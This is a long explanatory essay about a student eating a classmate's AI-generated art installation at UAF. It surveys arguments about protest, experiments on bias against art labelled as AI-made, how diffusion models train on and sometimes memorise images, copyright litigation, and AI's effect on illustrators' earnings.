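Addie Willsrud, a Fairbanks artist who is "vehemently against AI", told The Alaska Current that Granger's decision was "brilliant" and "harmless". It did little financial or lasting damage, since $220 covered the loss and the display was back up within three days, but Hahn said Dwyer was upset. Willsrud also found it offensive that someone could "type in a prompt, print something out and get a masters degree for it". That overstates the installation's role in the degree, because the university requires a separate thesis exhibition.

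She also argued that because AI does great environmental damage, an artist who wants to show that it is bad should refuse to use it, condemn it and make the point with their own artwork. Warren pressed Dwyer on a similar inconsistency, that he was still making art with AI after it had, by his account, led him into psychosis. Dwyer smiled and said, "I'm trying to wean myself off."

Willsrud's argument works best against an artist who calls for a boycott while using the product, but Dwyer wasn't calling for one. His artist's statement warned of a trend that "can be dangerous or unpredictable", but he also thought art should make room for new technology. Someone who still uses a technology can sincerely warn about it, and many people would find that warning more believable than one from someone who had never used it. The images Dwyer made during the episode are also evidence of it, in a way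 that a later painting couldn't be.

Her argument is stronger against any images he made afterwards. By then he knew the risk and could have used other materials, and a visitor could fairly ask what the extra pictures added. The UAF Department of Art's *AI & Creative Work Policy* (2026), updated the month after the protest, distinguishes using AI as a shortcut from work that examines "the systems and motives behind AI". Dwyer's installation could reasonably be considered the second kind, although a personal story about a chatbot doesn't necessarily examine the company that built it.

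### A protest without demands

Alyssa Quintyne, an artist, community organiser and UAF graduate, thought Granger's act was justified and even necessary, because it went viral and put pressure on the university. But she refused to call it a protest. She told The Alaska Current that protests have goals and demands, and that Granger's act had neither. She called it "a reactionary political statement", which she didn't mean as an insult, because he saw the exhibition, felt something and reacted.

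The philosophers Chrisman and Hubbs define protest in a way that partly supports her. In *Protest and Speech Act Theory* (2021), they argue that an act of protest communicates a negative judgement of something together with a call to put it right. Granger communicated the judgement clearly enough by eating the pictures, but anyone watching would have had to guess at the remedy he wanted, particularly as he answered questions only with gestures.

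But protesters can propose a remedy later. Chrisman and Hubbs open with the 2018 World Cup final, when four people in security uniforms ran onto the pitch and spectators had no obvious way to tell why. The Russian group Pussy Riot then claimed the action online and published a list of demands. Granger did something similar a week after his protest, when he asked the student senate for stronger AI policies. People also use the word "protest" more loosely. The Blog of the APA's *radical protest and moral justification* (2025) counts a child slamming a door after being grounded as a small protest, though a child who does this usually makes no demands. Quintyne's definition fits organised campaigns, which she knows from experience, better than it fits everything people call protest.

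Her justification for the act is less convincing. If attention makes destroying a student's work acceptable, destroying more of it, or something irreplaceable, could be even better. She didn't go that far. People have stolen and destroyed art of hers that she had no digital copies of, and she said she understood how painful that is. She also thought the public argument about the two students missed the point, and called the affair a consequence of white supremacy and white privilege on both sides. As a more serious harm, she cited data centres that raise people's electricity and water bills and push them out of their homes, which she said was already happening to communities of colour. If a company proposes one in Fairbanks, she expects Dwyer to testify against it.

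### Whether the target was a policy

Granger told Warren that he was protesting against "the school's AI policy specifically". That policy lets teachers in the College of Liberal Arts, which includes the art department, decide whether students may use AI in class. Hahn reported that Granger told the senators a film professor had "heavily encouraged" AI in a scriptwriting class the previous autumn, and that he had therefore dropped the class after two and a half weeks. This is only his account, but it suggests that the policy bothered him well before he saw Dwyer's wall. On the day, police recorded the narrower reason that the pictures were AI-generated.

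Dwyer had nothing to do with the scriptwriting class and didn't write the policy. The university was relaxed about AI in its classrooms and had also let AI art into its gallery, so the installation could serve as an example of what Granger disliked. It was reasonable to point to it as an example, but destroying it harmed a student who couldn't change the rules and not the people who could.

Opponents of AI art have challenged institutions directly. About 6,500 people signed an open letter asking the auction house Christie's to cancel a sale of AI art in early 2025, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). The letter damaged nobody's work, but it failed, and bidding opened as planned.

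Granger answered questions at the 20 January meeting of the student government, the Associated Students of the University of Alaska Fairbanks (ASUAF), which then passed a resolution urging the art department to consider stricter rules. The senate's chair, Bonnie Brennan, said in Wasilewski's *Recap of January 20 ASUAF Meeting* (2026) that the aim was to get the department to "look more closely at their policy". Granger told the senators that eating the pictures "had to be done". But the meetings are weekly and open to any student, so he could have asked for the same resolution without eating the pictures. He would probably have had a much smaller audience, though, and the senators might well have ignored him.

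## Experiments on how people judge art labelled as AI-made

How much effort Dwyer put in is unknown, but psychologists have studied how beliefs about effort and AI change people's opinion of a picture. Their participants are mostly strangers rating images on a screen, so the results are more useful for explaining why many people agreed with Granger than for settling whether he was right about Dwyer's work.

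### Effort as a sign of quality

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues gave people a poem and said that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Readers who believed it had taken 18 hours rated it higher. Experiments with paintings and a suit of armour had similar results, and beliefs about effort mattered more when the quality of the object was hard to judge. The researchers called this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people treat the effort put into something as a sign of its quality.

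The rule often works, since careful makers tend to produce better things, but people don't apply it consistently. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, first exposed participants either to the view that good art takes effort or to the view that it takes talent. Only participants exposed to the first view treated effort as a sign of quality. The same person can hold both views. Granger's argument will therefore persuade someone who is thinking of art as labour, and be much less persuasive to someone who thinks, as LeWitt did, that the idea is what counts.

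### One picture, two labels

Most researchers who study how people judge AI art show everyone the same picture, but tell some people that a human made it and others that AI did. Any difference in the average ratings must then come from the label, and is called the label effect. If researchers compared AI pictures with human ones instead, the human pictures might score higher because they were better pictures. Often each participant sees several pictures with a mixture of randomly assigned labels, so a picture labelled as AI-made for one person may be labelled as human-made for another.

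In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 participants 30 paintings from Artbreeder, a website that generates images, and labelled each one as made by a human or by AI. Participants rated each painting from 1 to 5. They liked the paintings labelled as human-made slightly more and found them slightly more beautiful. The gap was wider for ratings of how profound the paintings were, and widest for ratings of how much money they were worth.

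All 30 paintings were made by AI, including the ones labelled as human-made, in which people saw more depth. Whatever they found lacking in the rest therefore wasn't visible in the pictures. This counts against Granger's remark about "zero substance" if he meant something anyone could see by looking, but not against his argument about process, because a label is information about process.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. The first used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Andy Warhol and half AI images in the same styles. The AI label lowered ratings most for how expensive and how skilful the pictures looked, although more than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without labels. In the fourth experiment, people guessed that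 a painting had taken about 36 hours on average when they thought a human had made it, and about 18 when they thought AI had.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report an effect size, which compares the gap between two averages with the ordinary spread of the ratings. In an experiment from *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), people rated how much they liked paintings on a scale from 1 to 7. The same paintings averaged 5.29 with a human label and 4.87 with an AI label, a gap of 0.42. Individual ratings typically varied by about 1.01 points after the researchers allowed for some raters being more generous and some paintings more popular. Dividing 0.42 by 1.01 gives an effect size, written *d*, of 0.42.

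By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means that about 66% of the ratings under a human label are higher than the average rating under an AI label. If the label had no effect, the figure would be 50%. So the label does affect ratings, but many people still like a painting labelled as AI-made more than other people like the same painting labelled as human-made.

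Some experiments give higher figures. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 60 Chinese students rate 80 AI-made paintings from 1 to 9. Each painting kept the same label throughout, but a separate group who saw no labels had rated the two sets equally good.

| First experiment by | People | Pictures | Effect on liking (*d*) | Largest effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
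| Bellaiche and colleagues | 149 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.61 (worth) |
| Horton and colleagues | 119 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.57 (expensiveness) |
| Wang and colleagues | 65 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.42 (liking only) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 | 80 | 0.73 | 0.92 (aesthetic value) |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured the spread in different ways. Horton's 0.25 for liking corresponds to a gap of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Wang's gap was three and a half times as wide, but the *d* is less than twice as large. Zhang's figures seem to come from a formula meant for two separate groups, and Horton's method would reduce the 0.73 to about 0.51.

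The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of many experiments, which gives a steadier estimate than a single experiment. Labelling art as AI-made had a moderate effect on judgements about knowledge and meaning, such as how profound or skilful a work is (26 studies). It had small effects on feelings and liking (27 studies) and on basic visual impressions such as colour (six studies). Results varied a great deal between studies, and de Rooij concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see AI art.

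Age explains some of the variation, since older participants marked AI art down more. Granger, at 19, is in the age group with the weakest average bias. But Zhang's students were about 21 and showed some of the largest effects in these experiments, so age is a poor guide to the bias of any one group, let alone one person.

The results also depend on the experiment's design. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues showed one group only AI labels and another group no labels. The AI-label group still gave lower ratings for skill and price, but the differences in complexity and colourfulness disappeared. Most of that group (87%) still considered the great majority of the pictures to be art. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred human art when they had to choose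 between two pictures, but that a rating scale didn't reliably detect this preference.

Granger saw Dwyer's wall in a room with work by four other artists, presumably made without AI. That is close to the side-by-side layout in which an AI label lowers ratings the most. The layout may also have improved visitors' opinions of the other four artists' work. In two of Horton's experiments, people rated a painting labelled human-made as slightly more creative when they had just seen one labelled AI-made than when they had just seen another labelled human-made. This counts against Granger's claim that AI work takes away from other artists' accomplishments, at least in visitors' opinions, but it doesn't address artists' incomes.

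### Telling AI pictures apart, and liking them

Dwyer's wall label credited AI, so no visitor had to guess. It still matters to the argument about substance whether people can recognise AI pictures, and whether they like them when they don't know AI made them. If AI pictures were obviously empty, people ought to notice without a label.

In the largest test, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 unlabelled pictures in late 2024, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. On average, participants got 60.6% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and 37% of the human pictures for AI work. The blog's author had removed AI images with obvious faults, such as malformed hands, so the test used AI pictures that were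 good by 2024 standards.

Images from newer generators are probably harder to recognize as AI-made. Before their main experiments, Wang and colleagues made 200 paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image, a Google model, and showed each one beside a painting by a human. Participants earned more for correct answers, but they did no better than chance on most of the AI paintings.

AI-made pictures were 55.6% of the blog readers' favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged, a slight lean towards AI. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, also found that people's preferences leaned towards AI images. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people read poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky alongside five by an early version of ChatGPT, without names attached, and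 rated ChatGPT's higher.

Of the 1,106 readers who gave AI art the lowest possible score, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed that a human had made it. The group as a whole was slightly better than other readers at spotting AI pictures (63.9% correct), but not when they loved the picture. In every group, people were more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. The difference was about 22 percentage points after Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between people and between pictures.

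That could happen because people enjoy a picture more when they believe a human made it, or because they take their enjoyment as evidence that a human did. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. In either case, many people who sincerely reject AI art can't reliably reject it by sight. But these people were readers of one blog choosing among paintings and digital illustrations, not fake snapshots of a man and a chatbot.

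### Described effort, explanations and shared credit

Granger assumed that Dwyer was "just typing a prompt in". Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether he would have thought better of the pictures if he had known of more work behind them. They told 60 students that some paintings came from human artists, some from ordinary AI, and some from "SuperPainter", an invented system that had supposedly taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students thought the human artists had put in the most effort and ordinary AI the least. Their ratings of creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy followed the same order, but they didn't like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than ordinary AI's.

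SuperPainter also sounds like a better product, so students may have rated its pictures higher because they expected an expensive system to paint well. The story also described the effort of a company and a computer, whereas the dispute in Fairbanks was about one man's effort. An experiment closer to Dwyer's case would describe the same AI picture as the result of either one prompt or six hundred.

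In their second study, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people how much effort they thought each painting had taken. Perceived effort was more closely tied to liking when a painting was labelled as human-made than when it was labelled as AI-made. Once the researchers had accounted for other ratings, such as emotion and personal meaning, people liked paintings that seemed to have taken little effort slightly better under the AI label, and preferred the human label only for paintings that seemed to have taken the most effort. People seem to expect effort from a human and to be disappointed when they don't see it. If so, crediting a person as well as AI might lead viewers to judge the work more harshly when it seems to have taken little effort. The researchers didn't vary the effort themselves, though, so this correlation between ratings is weaker evidence than an experiment that did.

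Many viewers also want to see the work being done. *Struggle Premium*, a survey published in April 2026, found that 51.5% of participants agreed that perfect results with no visible process feel less meaningful. Participants most often chose a video of the work in progress as a sign of effort (23.1%), followed by the time spent (15.6%) and written explanations or notes (15%). A log of Dwyer's prompts and rejected images might therefore have led some visitors to view his work more favorably.

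A short explanation of a painting can also reduce the effect of an AI label. Wang and colleagues showed 127 people 24 paintings labelled as AI-made or human-made. About half of the people also got a text of some 30 words with each painting, drafted by GPT-4, describing what was in it and what it might suggest. The texts never mentioned a maker and were the same under both labels. The AI label lowered a painting's rating by 0.40 points out of 7 without the texts, but by only 0.12 with them. The texts raised ratings of paintings labelled as AI-made by about half a point, roughly twice as much as ratings of those labelled as human-made.

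Dwyer provided an artist's statement that told visitors about the maker and his state of mind, which Wang's texts deliberately left out. None of these experiments tested whether a true and painful story behind an AI picture makes people value it more. It might well do so, since such a story supplies the human experience that 64.3% of the people surveyed for *Struggle Premium* thought AI art lacked. It might also make some viewers wish the artist had painted the picture himself.

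In Horton's sixth experiment, 527 Americans saw a painting credited to "the artist Avery Taylor" working with an AI program. They rated its creativity 0.58 points below that of a painting credited to a human alone and 0.46 points above that of one credited to AI alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, also reports lower ratings for texts written with the help of AI. Several attempts to reduce the effect failed.

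Participants also estimated that Taylor had done 54% of the creative work if they had just seen a painting by AI alone, but 37% if they had just seen one by a human. Dwyer was in the less favourable position because other people's work surrounded his wall. His real share could have been higher or lower than visitors assumed. Horton and colleagues also described a partnership between a skilled artist and a machine that could paint by itself. They thought merely choosing a prompt was more like commissioning a painting, and Granger would probably agree.

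### Artists and other viewers

Granger spoke "as an artist", and artists may judge AI work more harshly than other people do. *Who made the paintings* (2022) compared art experts with people without art training in China. The experts gave lower ratings to paintings with an AI label and were less willing to buy them, while the other group showed no such preference. Horton and colleagues, however, found the label effect in the United States whether or not participants had a background in art. Their groups included people with some artistic experience but few working artists, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues excluded art students.

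People also tend to value their own work less when they make it with AI. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) ran three experiments asking 651 people in Britain and the United States about creative work they did with and without AI. Participants felt that the AI-assisted work expressed them less authentically, and it was associated with more guilt, shame and disgust. The difference in authenticity was linked to feeling that they had put less love into the work, even after the researchers accounted for effort and quality. Carson and colleagues also cite research in which using AI reduced experts' sense of ownership more than novices'. These averages don't show how Dwyer felt about pictures of himself.

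This suggests that Granger's word "effort" may cover several things, including time and personal investment. A person can spend weeks on prompts and still feel that little of themselves went into the result, and a viewer may suspect the same.

### Prejudice or a reasonable judgement

Part of the label effect, which researchers often call a bias, is reasonable. A visitor who learns that a machine did the rendering can reasonably give the artist less credit for skill and pay less for a picture that somebody can produce again in seconds. The large effects on judgments of skill, price and depth are therefore weak evidence of prejudice.

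The effect on brightness is harder to justify, because who made a picture can't change how bright it is. Participants in Horton's first experiment still rated pictures as slightly less bright (*d* of 0.21) and less colourful (0.30) under an AI label, and De Rooij's pooled figures show a similar small effect. A general dislike seems to have spread to unrelated qualities. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason. In its four experiments with 1,708 people, the AI label made work seem less creative and therefore less awe-inspiring, and the effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

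Worry about jobs can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues asked 120 students to choose between paintings by a company's staff and paintings by AI. Half read that the AI would make the staff's work easier, and half read that it might replace them. The second group chose the AI paintings less often, even when asked which painting was more delicate. A person can fairly object to a company replacing its artists, but that doesn't change how delicate a painting is. Wang and colleagues accept that some people rate AI art lower because of their values, for example about jobs or consent, and not because they have misunderstood the picture. Granger made this kind of objection when he complained that AI companies scrape artists' work.

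Wang and colleagues found that labelling paintings as AI-made lowered students' ratings more when the students had time to think. Some of the 126 students saw each painting for half a second while trying to remember a four-digit number, and the AI label lowered their ratings by 0.11 points. Among students who looked for at least five seconds and reflected first, it lowered ratings by 0.45 points. The hurried ratings were not merely random, because both groups preferred figurative paintings to abstract ones by a similar margin. But the researchers had asked the second group to consider the "intended creative meaning", which could encourage lower ratings for a maker that may not intend anything. The result fits a considered judgement better than a gut reaction, though a considered judgement can also be prejudiced.

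None of these experiments closely resembles a visit to the UAF gallery. Participants rated single pictures, mostly paintings, one after another. Dwyer showed 160 small images as one work, and much of his contribution was the subject, format and arrangement, which a rating of one image can't capture. De Rooij found stronger effects in online studies than in laboratories and galleries. In an interview reported by Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, de Rooij said that many researchers present AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how artists who use it experience it, and that this may provoke a stronger reaction than real exhibitions do. De Rooij has funding to run experiments in more realistic settings, such as galleries and museums, that present AI more as artists use it, and expected the first results in late 2026.

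## Whether image generators copy artists' work and cut their income

Granger's complaint that AI "chews up and spits out" other people's art is about how companies build image generators and how this affects artists, so experiments on viewers can't settle it. Companies train generators on enormous numbers of pictures, usually without asking the people who made them. Users can then prompt a generator to imitate an artist's style. Generators also produce nearly exact copies of particular pictures, but much more rarely.

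### From training pictures to a new one

The best-documented generator is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses and captions compiled by a German non-profit. The list contains no pictures, so anyone training on it has to download them first. Stability said it stored copies in the cloud and loaded temporary ones onto the training chips, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales' judgment in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. Training therefore does involve copying in the ordinary sense.

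Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a program that learns to remove random noise from pictures. In each round of training, software compresses a picture and adds some noise, like television static. The network receives the noisy version with its caption and predicts the noise. The software compares the prediction with the noise it added, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions more accurate.

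The arithmetic is simple for a single pixel, leaving out the compression:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). If *a* is 0.25, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4 becomes about 0.05. The network receives the 0.05 and should output −0.4. If it outputs −0.3, the squared error is 0.01, and the software changes the weights to shrink that error. It repeats this for millions of pictures.

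To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, guided by the user's prompt, and the software removes part of it. Repeating this a few dozen times leaves a picture. The process uses only the network's weights, not the training pictures. The same prompt rarely gives the same picture twice because the starting noise usually differs.

The weights are far too small to hold the whole training set. Professor Brox, an expert witness in the Getty case, pointed out that LAION-5B is about 220 terabytes, while the early Stable Diffusion models are 3.44 gigabytes. That is a little over half a byte for each picture listed in LAION-5B, less than the space needed to store one letter of text. But this is an average, and a model could hold a few pictures almost whole and nothing recognisable of the rest. A hundred pictures compressed to 50 kilobytes each would take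 up only about 0.15% of the model.

Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed in 2024 that image generators can stop copying their training pictures as the training set grows. They divided face photographs into two non-overlapping sets, trained a model on each, and started both models from the same noise. With few training photographs, each model reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same new face, which can't have been a copy of a photograph in either set. This counts against the popular idea that every generated picture is a collage. "Chewing up" is a fair description of the training, but most generated pictures are not copies of other people's pictures.

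### Imitating a style

Image generators can easily imitate a style, and users often ask them to. After OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, users widely shared family photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Hardly any of these pictures probably matched a frame from a Ghibli film. OpenAI said it would refuse requests for the style of an individual living artist but allow the broader styles of studios.

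Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, and AI companies rely on this. EVOX Productions is suing several of them over about 104,000 of its car photographs. In October 2026, three of the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Under the same rule, a New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette used AI to make book covers from his work. The artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

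The legal rule is a poor measure of who gets hurt, because an illustrator can lose commissions to a generator that imitates her style well without ever copying one of her pictures. Human artists have always imitated each other, but a person needs months or years to learn someone else's style, and few people will then work in it for almost nothing.

### Searching for near-exact copies

A model memorises a training item when it stores it so closely that it can reproduce it nearly unchanged. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known search for memorised images. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and used each caption as a prompt 500 times, which produced 175 million images.

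Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 images for a caption came out nearly identical, the model had probably memorised something, and the researchers compared the result with the original. They measured the distance between two pictures as the square root of the average squared difference between their pixels, so 0 means identical and 1 means all black against all white. A generated portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz was only 0.031 from her Wikipedia photograph. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but more than 0.3 from every training picture, so they didn't count it as a copy.

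The researchers found 94 copies at a distance below 0.15. Checking the most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. The rate for ordinary captions should be lower, because the researchers chose the pictures most likely to be memorised. But their strict definition misses pictures that are copied only in part.

A few weeks earlier, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues had used a looser definition of a copy in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). They generated images from 9,000 captions chosen at random from a set of 12 million pictures, then used copy-detection software to score how closely each image resembled a training picture. About 1.88% scored above their cut-off, which also included images that repeated only an object or a background. This is about 60 times the other team's rate, and most of the gap probably comes from what each team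 counted as a copy.

| Search | What the researchers tried | Copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on DALL-E 2 before removing duplicates | 50,000 prompts | fewer than 500 | under 1% of prompts |
| *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, on Stable Diffusion | 9,000 random captions | partial copies included | 1.88% of images |
| Nasr and colleagues, on Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most-duplicated captions | 109 | 0.03% of captions |
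| Nasr and colleagues, on 16 small models | 1.05 million images without prompts | 1,280 | 2.6% of training pictures |

The last row comes from models that were each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures 32 pixels across. Small training sets make memorisation more likely, so the 2.6% is a poor guide to commercial systems.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these searches depended on outside help, such as captions or access to the training pictures. Ordinary users have neither, and outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for a company that keeps its training set secret. Some copies are still easy to get. In early 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film concept artist Reid Southen published near-exact copies of film frames they had obtained from Midjourney with short prompts,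 some of which didn't name a film.

### Why duplicated pictures come out again

During training, one picture has only a small influence on the weights, and other pictures push them in different directions. A picture that appears hundreds of times pushes the weights in the same direction each time. Suppose a potter posts one photograph of a vase, while 500 online shops use the same film poster with similar captions. After five passes through the data, the network has trained on the vase five times and the poster 2,500 times. At that point, memorising the poster reduces the error more than learning about posters in general does.

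Nasr and colleagues extracted pictures most often when the training set held at least 100 near-duplicates of them, though they had searched only among duplicated pictures. Very unusual pictures are also at risk of extraction, because a network can't easily represent them together with anything else. Of the 500 most unusual pictures in the training set of Imagen, a Google model, they recovered three, each of which appeared only once. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none.

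Exact copying therefore most threatens the owners of famous images, such as film studios. Image generators are much less likely to reproduce a little-known artist's work, even though it is just as likely to have been used in training.

Companies can remove duplicate images before training. OpenAI took out about a quarter of the pictures for DALL-E 2, repeated its search for copies and found none. But *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that even systems trained on de-duplicated data reproduced what Webster called templates, images that match a training picture except in some region. For example, a shop might photograph one phone case and paste a hundred designs onto it. Duplicate-detection software may treat these as a hundred different pictures, while the network learns the same case and background from all of them. Webster also extracted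 training pictures from Midjourney's fourth version.

Since 2025, research has focused more on why models memorise pictures and how to prevent it than on counting copies. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues showed in 2025 that the amount of training a model needs before it starts to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training pictures, while the amount it needs to make good new images stays about the same. A company with a large and varied training set can therefore stop training after the model makes good images but before it starts to memorise. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) traces copying to the first steps of removing noise. For a memorised caption, the network's early predictions overshoot towards the training picture, and the starting noise soon makes no difference. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation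 partly to the numbers that represent the prompt, which come from outside the picture-making network.

*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews work showing that partial copies are harder to detect and prevent than whole ones. It also reports that generators adapted with a common method that needs little computing power memorise more when the method changes more of the model. Hobbyists often use this method to adapt generators to a single artist's portfolio, so the low rates for Stable Diffusion as released may understate the risk to that artist.

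### What the courts have decided

By early December 2026, no court in the three best-known cases about image generators had decided whether a company may train one on artists' pictures without permission.

The oldest American case is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists brought in January 2023 against Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt. They added Runway in an amended complaint that November. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead, finding only that the allegations were plausible. The artists are also suing Midjourney under American trade mark law, the Lanham Act, partly over its promotion of a list of artists whose styles it could imitate. On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed a hearing in the case to 29 September 2027. It will cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a wider class and whether either side can win without a trial.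 No trial date has been set. Orrick wrote that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances", according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* went to trial in London in June 2025, but by the end Getty had abandoned the claims that would have mattered most to artists. It dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. The High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) explains that when the judge, Joanna Smith, formally dismissed these claims in December, she had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

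Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned imports. Getty argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" because training it in Britain would have been illegal. Smith rejected this in November 2025. She held that the weights store none of Getty's works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The judgment is consistent with the extraction studies. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training pictures, but Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of its works and didn't try to prove it. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on cases where an artist can show that a model reproduces her picture. A week later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and treated the memorised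 text in the model as a copy.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some generated pictures carried its watermarks. Most were versions of its subsidiary iStock's watermark, and Smith found only one infringing example of Getty's own, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025). A watermark is an extreme case of a duplicated part of an image, since the same mark appears on millions of otherwise different photographs.

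Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty is also suing Stability in the United States and plans to use the London findings of fact there, including that its pictures were used in training. A win on appeal would affect many others besides Getty, but it would not revive the claims about training and outputs that Getty abandoned.

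The film studios have a stronger case on outputs. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. The studios say Midjourney produces images of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. *Midjourney*, an article on a Ukrainian news site (Sizov, 2026), reports the company's reply that its training was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Midjourney has also demanded records of the studios' use of AI, arguing that they may be doing in private what they are suing over.

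The court hasn't ruled on either training or outputs. Its most useful step so far was to approve an agreement between the two sides on 29 September 2026. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The studios' experts will be able to compare Midjourney's output with the actual training set, which independent researchers can't do. Midjourney had also asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it is liable for helping its users infringe, and that request was still pending in October. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose it.

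Training is less likely to count as fair use if it damages the market for the originals. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that authors could often win by showing that AI products flood the market with competing works. The authors in this case had produced too little evidence of that. If other judges accept the argument, artists who can prove lost income may have a case even when no generated picture copies theirs.

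### What has happened to artists' earnings

The best evidence comes from websites where customers hire freelancers, because they have records of jobs and payments from before and after image generators appeared. Demand for online freelancers also changed after the pandemic, so researchers separate out AI's effect by comparing the change in exposed work, such as illustration, with the change in work that AI affected less. If illustration jobs fall by 20% and the other jobs by 5%, researchers attribute about 15 percentage points of the drop in illustration jobs to AI.

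Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used this method on Upwork, one of the largest such sites. After the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022, freelancers in design, image editing and art got about 4% fewer jobs a month and earned about 9% less than the comparison implied they would have without these tools. In the main analysis, which covers writers after the release of ChatGPT, a good record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost more.

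*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, covers nearly 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for image work such as graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. This is larger than the Upwork figure for jobs, but the paper counts posts rather than payments, and some posts never lead to a hire. Clients who keep hiring an illustrator they trust may also not post the work at all.

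Both studies are good evidence that image generators reduced demand for some commissioned work, but they are a weaker guide to 2026. Their data end within about a year of the first popular generators, and current ones are far better at hands, lettering and following instructions, so the losses have probably grown. Freelance sites also specialise in small jobs for customers who care about price, and neither study covers the different market of painters who sell originals through galleries.

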